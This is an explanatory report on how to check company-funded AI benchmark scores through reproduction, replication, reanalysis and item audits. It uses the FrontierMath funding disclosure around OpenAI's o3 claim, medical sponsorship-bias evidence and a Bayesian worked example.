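# Checking company-funded AI benchmarks: what replication and independent reanalysis can establish

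## What a company-funded benchmark is and which parts of it can be checked

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks might be multiple-choice chemistry questions, problems from a mathematics competition, or bugs to fix in real software. A marking procedure decides which of the model's attempts succeed, and the score is usually a percentage. A benchmark counts as company-funded here if a firm with a commercial interest in the scores, called the sponsor, pays for it, owns it, builds it or runs it.

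Benchmark results have long influenced AI funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and their poor results helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won by such a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, that deep learning became the dominant approach. A government agency set the speech test and university researchers built ImageNet, so neither had a model to sell. Companies that sell models now write, buy or run many of the tests behind the headline scores. Each score depends on several separate decisions, some of which are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

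### One question, from the page to the press release

GPQA-Diamond is a convenient example because it is a very simple benchmark. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, each with four options. The writers intended the questions to be too hard for a non-expert with a search engine.

A benchmark item is a question together with its reference answer, which the marker treats as correct. Whoever commissions the items can influence their subjects and difficulty, and may get to read them before anyone else. If the items are public, an outsider with the right expertise can work through the question to check whether the reference answer is correct, but otherwise they have to negotiate access or rely on someone else's account.

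A model receives each question through a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools and a budget. For GPQA-Diamond, the scaffold is little more than a template explaining how to answer, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, found four different wordings in four public versions of the test. Their default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) ranged from 0 to 1. One open model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across various prompts and temperatures, a spread that chance alone could produce on 198 questions. Scaffolds matter much more when the model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. A company testing its own model can tune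 the scaffold to that model and use a generic one for competitors. Outsiders can tell only if the company releases the scaffold or describes it in detail.

A model's name only partly identifies what was tested. The company running the test also chooses the version, the amount of reasoning the model may do and the service that hosts it. An outsider normally reaches the model over the internet and cannot inspect it. Epoch AI found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning setting when requests came through the reseller OpenRouter, so all three effort levels gave the same performance.

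Next the grader marks the answer. For GPQA-Diamond a short script looks for the chosen letter. For SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software tests runs on the repaired code, and for free-form answers a second language model often does the marking. A sponsor that writes the grader decides how to treat a correct answer in an odd format, and which model acts as judge. This is one of the easier parts to inspect, provided the grader is public, since anyone can feed it answers already known to be right or wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to compare a model judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. (The network has ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.)

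This process produces a run log, the full record of what the model received, did and answered on each item. The same guide tells evaluators to keep the inputs, the outputs and the judge's log, along with the model version, the host, the exact version of the code and every setting. With the log, an outsider can trace a doubtful mark back to the answer behind it instead of seeing only the total. A company that tests its own model holds the log and decides who reads it, and disclosure is still weak. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning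 to emerge".

Averaging benchmark results requires deciding how to count repeated attempts and what to do with runs that break. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% (if it failed every missing problem) to 71.4% (if it solved every one). An outsider can calculate these bounds if the company publishes the score and the number of problems it ran.

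The last step is publishing a headline number, usually in a chart beside competitors' numbers. The company is free to choose the benchmarks, the settings and the competitors. Outsiders can inspect the published results, but they can rarely tell what the company left out.

### How companies take part

Paying an outside group is the most visible kind of involvement, and the company may or may not own the resulting benchmark. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Support can also be much smaller. OpenRouter, the reseller mentioned above, paid for the usage credits in Epoch AI's comparison of model hosts, which included criticism of OpenRouter's own service. Epoch AI disclosed the gift and kept control of the text.

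A company can also write a test in-house, which gives it control of the items, the answers and the grader. Or it can run a university's test on its own model. It then controls the scaffold, the model settings, the log and the averaging, though people tend to read the score as independent because the questions are. Every developer, including those that have never paid for a benchmark, also chooses which scores to publish.

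Firms that sell training data have a different interest. Scale AI, which sells such data to model developers, made Humanity's Last Exam (a broad test of expert knowledge) with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and it also built SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. A data seller doesn't gain directly when one model beats another, but it does gain if developers adopt its test as a target and buy data to raise their scores. The developers being tested may also be its customers. If the same experts write both the test questions and the training material for sale, the two could unintentionally come to resemble each other.

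That worry is a form of contamination, which is the exposure of a model to benchmark items or answers before the test. It can happen by accident, when a public benchmark ends up in the text that developers collect for training, and it can raise scores without any gain in ability. The usual protection is a held-out set, meaning items whose questions, answers or both stay hidden from the sponsor and all developers. How much stays hidden varies. For 50 FrontierMath problems, OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions. NIST goes further in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data that the agency keeps sequestered. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) notes that model developers have no access to those datasets.

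All these funding ties (payment, ownership, employment, promised access) give a firm a motive or an opportunity to influence the result. They are reasons to look harder, but they don't demonstrate an error. A demonstrated error is a specific fault that other people can confirm, with an estimate of how much it changed the reported result. Demonstrating one requires one of four kinds of checking.

### Four kinds of check

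| Check | What the checker does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Runs the same test on the same model with the same materials | Does the score come back? |
| Replication | Tests the same claim with new items or an independently built test | Does the claim hold beyond these particular questions? |
| Reanalysis | Recomputes the conclusions from results already on record, without running the model again | Does the published number follow from the results? |
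| Item audit | Has experts review the items and the grader | Do right answers get marked right, and wrong ones wrong? |

Suppose a company announces that its model scores 80% on a 100-question test. A university group obtains the questions, the scaffold, the grader and access to the same model, reruns the test and gets 79%. The reproduction has succeeded because the company's procedure yields about the score it reported.

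The group then asks for the original question-by-question results and reanalyzes them. The model had run out of time on five questions, and the grader had dropped them without reporting it. The company had counted 76 right answers out of 95, which is 80%, but the score is 76% when all 100 questions are counted. The reproduction could not have caught this, because the same grader dropped the time-outs in the second run too.

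In the item audit, subject experts check all 100 questions and find six wrong reference answers. The model had answered five of these questions correctly but lost the marks. On the sixth, it had gained a mark by giving the same wrong answer as the key. The corrected score is therefore 76 + 5 − 1 = 80 out of 100, so the headline figure is right, although nobody at the company knew about these errors.

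Then the group writes 100 fresh questions of the same kind, and the model gets 62. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 6 percentage points, so a drop of 18 points is nearly three standard errors. Luck in the draw of questions is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The replication has failed, but the cause can't be determined from that alone. The model may have seen the old questions in training, or the new ones may be harder.

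Reproductions have often matched the scores that companies reported. Epoch AI compared the accuracy that developers reported for their own models on GPQA with its own runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found close agreement for most developers. Systematic overstatement looked rare. This is good evidence that companies were not making up their numbers on that benchmark. The agreement does not establish whether the questions are sound or had leaked into training data, because a reproduction uses the same questions.

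Some research communities use "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, swapped its two definitions to match usage elsewhere, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. It now calls a result reproduced when a different team gets it with the same experimental setup, and replicated when the setup is different too. This report does the same. Older computing papers may mean the reverse, and many newer ones use the terms loosely. For example, the scripts "to replicate the results" that came with only four of 24 benchmarks would be called reproduction scripts here.

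### Why company announcements matter so much now

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs. They picked 11 prominent developers, using Stanford University's AI Index and standings on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. They then manually recorded every benchmark the companies mentioned in their announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. They left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, because they wanted to see what companies tell the general public.

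They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequent, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most frequent in 16.0%. A reader who compares two companies' announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common. Some of this variation must come from models that do different things, such as producing images or speech, so it does not necessarily mean that companies choose tests that flatter their models.

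The developers also helped create many of the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on one of its own models, and 52.8% of those dated from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. Across the whole collection, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%.

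The figure of 36 probably understates company funding because it is based on who created each test, not who paid for it. A benchmark that a company commissions from an outside group can have no company authors. The count also excludes tests from data sellers that have no model of their own in the sample.

Published criticism does not seem to slow adoption much. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, which found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the reference answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the 2025 announcements came afterwards. Since July is the middle of the year, that share is roughly what one would expect if companies had kept mentioning the benchmark as often as before.

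Auditors have begun to choose benchmarks from the same announcements. For part of its sample, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collects the benchmarks in the headline tables of five recent model releases and keeps those cited by at least two. This is a sensible way to find the most influential benchmarks, but it excludes any that only their own maker cites. For those, the company may hold every part of the test, from the items to the log.

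## Writing down the claim and what the sponsor controlled

Anyone who wants to check a company's score first needs to know exactly what the company claimed and who controlled the test. An outsider can write down much of this on the day of the announcement, without seeing the test questions or running the model, and then ask the company for whatever is missing.

A good example is OpenAI's December 2024 claim about its o3 model on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built. The announcement left out several details needed to check the claim, and most of the facts about what OpenAI controlled came out a month later.

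### Turning the headline into a testable sentence

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to Coconote's machine transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". OpenAI's chart, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, shows 2.0% and 25.2%.

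In this form the claim is almost impossible to refute. It means only that some version of o3, run in some way, solves more than 25% of some set of FrontierMath problems. If a university group ran o3 and got 12%, OpenAI could reply that the group used a different version of the model, gave it less time or weaker tools, or picked harder problems. The group couldn't show otherwise, because the announcement specified almost none of these things. Epoch AI faced the same difficulty in April 2025, when its own test gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had claimed, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported.

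A refutable claim needs all of the following details.

| Detail to record | What OpenAI disclosed for o3 in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Date and place of the claim | Livestream, 20 December 2024 |
| Model version | "o3", not yet on release |
| Benchmark version and subset | FrontierMath 2024-11-26 (from an employee's thread) |
| Scaffold | Nothing |
| Token or time budget | "Aggressive", with no number |
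| Attempts per problem | Nothing explicit |
| Scoring rule | Nothing explicit |
| Comparison | All other models, under 2% |

One model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI did not release o3 that day, so very few outsiders could run the model behind the claim. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested the December model on its own puzzles. Its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls that model "o3-preview" and distinguishes it from the o3 that customers later received.

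The benchmark's name is just as imprecise, because a score "on FrontierMath" could refer to any of several problem sets. The blogger thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, quoted a thread in which Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, gave the version as 2024-11-26. That version had 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, whereas Epoch AI's own tests in 2025 used a later set of 290. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark again after finding many faulty problems, and the new version has 338 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

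The scaffold can matter more than either. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series, with two scores on the same 477 SWE-bench Verified problems, both at high reasoning effort. The model scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools.

Epoch AI's own settings for FrontierMath are a good example of what to publish about the budget and scoring rule. It allows each attempt 1,000,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and makes the model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold because models kept running out. It gave the benchmark a new version number so that readers could tell old scores from new ones, and it reran a selection of recent models.

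It is unclear how many attempts o3 was given to reach the 25.2%. OpenAI drew o3's bar in two shades, with the darker part reaching only about 7%, and did not explain them. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) points out that in OpenAI's earlier charts for o1, the model before o3, solid bars meant accuracy on one attempt and the shaded part meant a majority vote among 64 attempts. If OpenAI kept to that convention, o3 scored about 7% on a single try. But Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, described the 25.2% as a first-attempt score in a post that thezvi also quoted. His description is not conclusive, because Epoch AI had no part in running OpenAI's test. The number of attempts can change scores on this benchmark a lot. By Besiroglu's figures, earlier models such as o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems on the first attempt, and about 6% when they needed only one success in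 eight tries.

If OpenAI used all 180 problems, no single run could score 25.2%, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs (136 correct answers over three runs would give 25.2%) or scored a different number of problems. Neither would be improper, but a checker would need to know which it was.

The 2% figure came from Epoch AI's earlier tests of older models from OpenAI and other companies, while OpenAI tested o3 itself, with different software and an unknown amount of computing. Some of the jump from 2% to 25% could therefore come from the setup rather than the model. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by running an older model under the same aggressive settings and publishing that score.

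A dated copy of the claim is also useful. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch page for its Astra model. A score for Anthropic's competing Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's own score on one test was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said that it always verifies scores before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That may well be so, but a checker who copied a score before it changed would be testing a claim that the company no longer makes.

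With every available detail filled in, the o3 claim reads like this:

> The unreleased o3 model of December 2024 gave the correct final answer to 25.2% of the 180 problems in FrontierMath version 2024-11-26, using [unknown tools], up to [unknown number] tokens per problem, and [one attempt, or a vote among an unknown number of attempts]. The best earlier model scored 2.0% in Epoch AI's own test.

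Six weeks later, OpenAI made a much better FrontierMath claim for o3-mini. OpenAI wrote that the model, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in the hardest tier. It called the numbers provisional and still omitted the token budget and the benchmark version. Even so, if an outsider had got 15% under the same conditions, OpenAI would have needed to explain the discrepancy.

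### Filling in the control table

A sponsor can state its claim perfectly and still have controlled the whole test. The checker therefore also records who held each kind of control, and it helps to keep this separate from who paid.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, paid for Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but had little control. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It then published a score of 2% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and noted that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

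OpenAI's position in December 2024 was very different. The last column of the table gives the date when the public could have learned each fact.

| Question | FrontierMath and the o3 claim | Public from |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI (the technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot) | "Support" from OpenAI on 20 December 2024; details in January 2025 |
| Who owns the items? | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned | January 2025 |
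| Who saw the questions? | Epoch AI and OpenAI, but no rival developer | January 2025 |
| Who saw the answers? | Epoch AI and OpenAI; a 50-problem exception was unfinished | January 2025 |
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI | Implied on 20 December 2024; explicit in January 2025 |
| Who could block or delay publication? | OpenAI could delay the naming of the sponsor and refuse to let others see the items, but could not stop Epoch AI publishing scores | January 2025 |
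| Who chose the figures? | OpenAI | 20 December 2024 |

OpenAI's access gave it an advantage over its competitors, because a company with both the problems and the answers can test its models, including unfinished versions, as often as it likes. Other developers get a FrontierMath score when Epoch AI runs their models. Those runs can also expose the questions, since whoever hosts the model receives them. For data security, Epoch AI tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through Fireworks, a separate host.

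Ownership also affects who can check the benchmark. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned questions and answers to anyone else, so a mathematician who suspects that an answer is wrong may need the sponsor's consent to see it. But Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, so OpenAI can't suppress an unfavourable score.

Epoch AI has since set different terms for another benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but promises to grant that access uniformly and never exclusively, so that no developer can buy an advantage its rivals are unable to get.

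### How the arrangement became public

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Under the agreement, Epoch AI needed permission to publicly name OpenAI. It asked for permission before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement, so Epoch AI launched the benchmark without naming the main sponsor.

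More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf, according to meemi, a pseudonymous contractor on the project. These precautions would have suggested that no AI company would see the work. Many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying for it, and meemi was sure that some would have declined if they had known.

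On 20 December, about seven hours before the livestream, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." A reader could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. In the livestream, Chen credited the benchmark to Epoch AI and called its problems novel and unpublished. McAleese went further in his thread, calling FrontierMath "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" and its problems "held-out".

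Many researchers use "held-out" for anything that a developer keeps out of training, and McAleese may have meant only that. But a held-out set in the stricter sense is also hidden from the sponsor, and these problems were not.

In January 2025 meemi described the arrangement on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Besiroglu replied with an apology. He explained that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. According to The Decoder, he also said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

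In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly. It could therefore have told every contributor about the sponsorship before they wrote a problem. Epoch AI admitted that its communication should have been more systematic and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

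#### The verbal agreement

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Because the agreement wasn't written down, outsiders can't tell what the two sides counted as training or what would happen if OpenAI broke it.

A developer that kept the promise could still benefit from having the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that OpenAI probably would not have trained on such a valuable dataset, but that access could help it in other ways. For example, it could use the scores to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose a company tests ten versions on the benchmark, without training on any of the problems, and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will on average be about 3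 points above its true level.

#### The changing description of the held-out set

In the same reply, Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had not seen one part of the benchmark, which "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, soon clarified that Epoch AI was still developing that part. He believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until that part was ready.

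The later statement corrected other details about the 50-problem set. OpenAI would get the questions, so the set would not be entirely unseen. OpenAI would also own the problems, whereas, according to meemi, Besiroglu had said on 20 December that the set was independently funded.

The most important correction to the o3 claim is that, if the set was unfinished in January, Epoch AI can't have used it to verify a score that OpenAI announced in December. Glazer's plan for building the set, which Montti reported for Search Engine Journal, was sensible. Epoch AI would produce a larger batch of new problems in the same way as before, then choose the set from it at random. Random selection matters because a deliberately easy or hard set would not be comparable with the rest of the benchmark.

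#### OpenAI's denial

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry's claims, called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when he published his article on 21 January. In the original post, meemi had also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, that is, to check models during development.

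McAleese then denied that OpenAI had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. He said that the company had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after it chose the version to announce. If true, this would rule out using the problems to select a model version as well as to train one. The denial is specific enough to check against download records and dated model files, but only OpenAI has them.

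The timing makes the denial more plausible. meemi accepted that the validation rumour was misleading if McAleese was right, and noted that work on the dataset had begun only around September, which left little time for it to influence a model that OpenAI announced in December. That argument doesn't apply to later models, which OpenAI could develop with access to the problems from the start, and McAleese's denial covered only o1 and o3.

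### What this leaves open

Epoch AI's own statements show that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and had the answers when it ran the test, and that the public did not know this when it heard the result. This serious failure of disclosure wronged the contributors in particular, whatever o3's true score was.

None of this shows that the score was wrong, because the control table would have the same entries whether OpenAI opened the files once, ran o3 fairly and reported what it found, or whether it tuned the model on the problems for weeks.

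## How much a funding tie should lower trust

Readers usually have to decide whether to believe a company's score before anyone has checked it. If the company also paid for the test, readers could ignore the payment, reject the score, or trust it somewhat less. Scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly over drug trials, and medicine has much better figures than AI on how far sponsored results differ from others.

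### What a motive is evidence of

In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine defined conflicts of interest as "circumstances that create a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgement. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* compares such circumstances to a chemical hazard, which exists even if nobody has fallen ill. Similarly, a conflict of interest exists as soon as the money changes hands, even if the judgement turns out to be sound. By this definition, OpenAI's late-disclosed funding of FrontierMath was a conflict of interest regardless of o3's true score.

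Some scientists think readers should disregard funding ties. In 1993, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called journals' conflict-of-interest rules a "new McCarthyism" in science, arguing that they invite readers to judge authors instead of their work. *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* recounts that the Society of Toxicology adopted a similar principle in 1998, that research should stand on its scientific merit "without regard for the funding source". The medical journal *The Lancet* once refused to use statistical reviewers who worked in the pharmaceutical industry. It conceded that this policy was wrong after one such statistician asked whether his employer alone made his scientific opinion worthless, according to *Academic Debate*.

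This argument is hard to refute when the data are open. If a company publishes every answer its model gave and the mark each answer received, anyone can add up the marks, and the total doesn't depend on who paid. Rejecting a correct total because of who funded it would be an ad hominem.

Most readers of a benchmark score have only a chart. They are relying on the company's word, so it is reasonable to ask what the company stands to gain. Inferring bias from a financial interest still takes some care. In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a lifelong smoker's case and contended that the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to treating every conviction or interest as a financial conflict. They argue that commercial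 sponsorship systematically biases research at all stages, and that disclosure alone is not an adequate remedy.

A funder can influence every stage of a benchmark, but open data covers only the later ones. Suppose a company releases full logs showing that its model fixed 71% of the bugs in a set of Python programs. Outsiders can confirm that figure, but they can't tell from the logs that the model also did badly on a Java test, which the company left out of the announcement. Or suppose a sponsor commissions a mathematics benchmark and asks for problems with short numerical answers because its model is good at those. The benchmark would favour the sponsor even if every problem were correct and every answer fairly marked.

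Rothman's argument holds for the calculation, because a successful check makes the motive irrelevant, but not for the choice of what to measure, because the data don't include the discarded options. How often sponsors make self-serving choices is an empirical question.

### Sponsored results in medicine

Most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, so researchers can compare results by sponsor to see whether industry funding affects the findings. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of studies that have done this since the mid-1990s.

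The standard reference is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the rest to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

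A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the drug, about 64 of every 100 industry trials do. If both groups tested equally good drugs, sponsorship would account for the extra 14, or about a fifth of the favourable industry results. That would be a substantial distortion, but most of the favourable results would not depend on sponsorship.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether industry trials were of lower quality than other trials. The industry trials were no worse on the standard criteria, such as whether researchers properly assigned patients to treatments at random, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The usual quality checks therefore did not explain the gap.

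Several things could explain why company-funded drug trials tend to favour their sponsors' products. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a poor dose of a good one, and then run the trial impeccably. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. More innocently, companies may drop unpromising drugs early and pay for large trials only when they expect to win. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so comparing company-funded trials with others can't cleanly separate these causes. A company-funded benchmark could likewise pass a thorough audit of its questions and still favour its sponsor through the choice of task or competitor.

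Most smaller studies found an effect in the same direction. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship, although most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias by the standard criteria. With only four industry reviews, the size of the effect is very uncertain (the confidence interval for the relative risk is 2.3 to 127).

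*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers a larger sample of 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Making the protocol public made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the argument about open data, since publishing a protocol lets readers see what the company decided to test but doesn't make that decision neutral.

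Industry funding does not always go with larger reported effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger effects when industry did not sponsor them. Yet the written conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry studies and 21 of 28 others. One plausible reason for the smaller effects in industry studies is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal results overstate the drug's effect. AI developers may have a similar incentive, since they need accurate scores for internal decisions and flattering ones only for announcements.

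### Company scores against outside scores

AI has no comparable body of evidence. In the best comparison so far, described earlier, developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores closely matched those from independent runs.

However, this base rate covers a fairly narrow set of cases. Anyone can rerun a simple test with public questions, so a company that exaggerated its score would risk quick exposure. Private benchmarks lack that deterrent, particularly when the sponsor decides who may see the questions.

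The agreement doesn't extend to every benchmark. Epoch AI warns that small differences in setup can add up to results "that differ substantially from the scores reported by model developers". It doesn't report how often this happens across benchmarks, so we can't use its warning to estimate how often a rerun would reproduce a company's score on, for example, a private coding test.

Even if companies consistently reported higher scores than independent evaluators got, that would be weak evidence of inflation, because technical failures tend to lower the evaluators' scores. If the service hosting a model cuts off an answer or refuses a request because of heavy traffic, the grader may record a wrong answer. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, between its own interface and the standard one that many outsiders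 use.

The record supports lowering trust only slightly because of the company's interest when a test is simple and public. There is very little record for private or complicated tests, and medicine's ratio of 1.27 is a starting point, though it comes from a rather different field.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how these factors combine. All the inputs here are invented.

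Suppose there are 100 cases in which a company announces that its new model beats the best competitor on some benchmark, and the new model really is better in 60 of them.

An evaluator with no stake in the result tests all 100. It correctly reports a lead in 54 of the 60 cases where the lead is real, and through honest mistakes also reports a lead in 4 of the other 40. When this evaluator reports a lead, the chance that the lead is real is 54/58, or 93%.

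If the company does the testing instead, it also reports 54 of the 60 real leads. But it can pick the settings and drop unlucky runs, so it reports a lead in 20 of the 40 cases where there isn't one. The chance that a reported lead is real falls to 54/74, or 73%. The company reports 74 leads to the evaluator's 58, a ratio of 1.28, close to the ratio Lundh and colleagues found for drug trials.

Outsiders can then check the result by recalculating it from published logs. In this example, we assume that this exposes half of the false leads, the ones caused by errors in marking and arithmetic, and never rejects a real one. A stronger check is to build and run a new test, which we assume confirms 85% of real leads and 10% of false ones.

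| What the reader knows | Chance the lead is real if an unconnected evaluator reported it | Chance the lead is real if the company reported it | Cost of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the announcement | 93% | 73% | 20 points |
| Recalculation from the logs agrees | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| A fresh outside test agrees | 99% | 96% | 3 points |

The funding tie lowers trust by 20 points when the reader has only an announcement, and by 3 points after a good replication. The drop after a recalculation is in between, because recalculation can't detect a false lead that came from the choice of settings.

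The weakest input is the company's 20 false leads out of 40. If it were 8 out of 40, the chance that an unchecked lead is real would be 87% instead of 73%. People who disagree about how far to trust a company's benchmark are often disagreeing about this rate, and it would help if they made that clear.

The example also shows why a funding tie alone can't count against a claimed lead. Suppose a company announces a lead in 90% of cases whether or not one exists. Out of 100 cases, it would report 54 real leads and 36 false ones, so the chance that any one is real would be 60%, the same as before the announcement. The reader should then ignore the announcement, not treat it as evidence that the model is worse. A critic who wants to show that the lead is false needs evidence besides the funding tie.

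### What the independence rules require

Rules for evaluators are meant to reduce that false-lead rate before anyone runs a test. The best-known set in AI is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, founded and chairs the forum.

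AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general, including safety assessments that rest on expert judgement as well as benchmark scores. Under AEF-1, the tested system's developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts, and a checklist at the end shows readers how well each evaluation met the requirements.

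The standard allows payment for assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write it, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which ones were paid for and never accepts funding that depends on the findings. Developers can identify confidential information for removal before SecureBio publishes, but they can't use this to hide an unfavourable result. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and compares models' scores on the private questions with their scores on the rest. This comparison is more useful to a sceptical reader than a promise of good character, because a mismatch between the scores could reveal a problem regardless of anyone's intentions.

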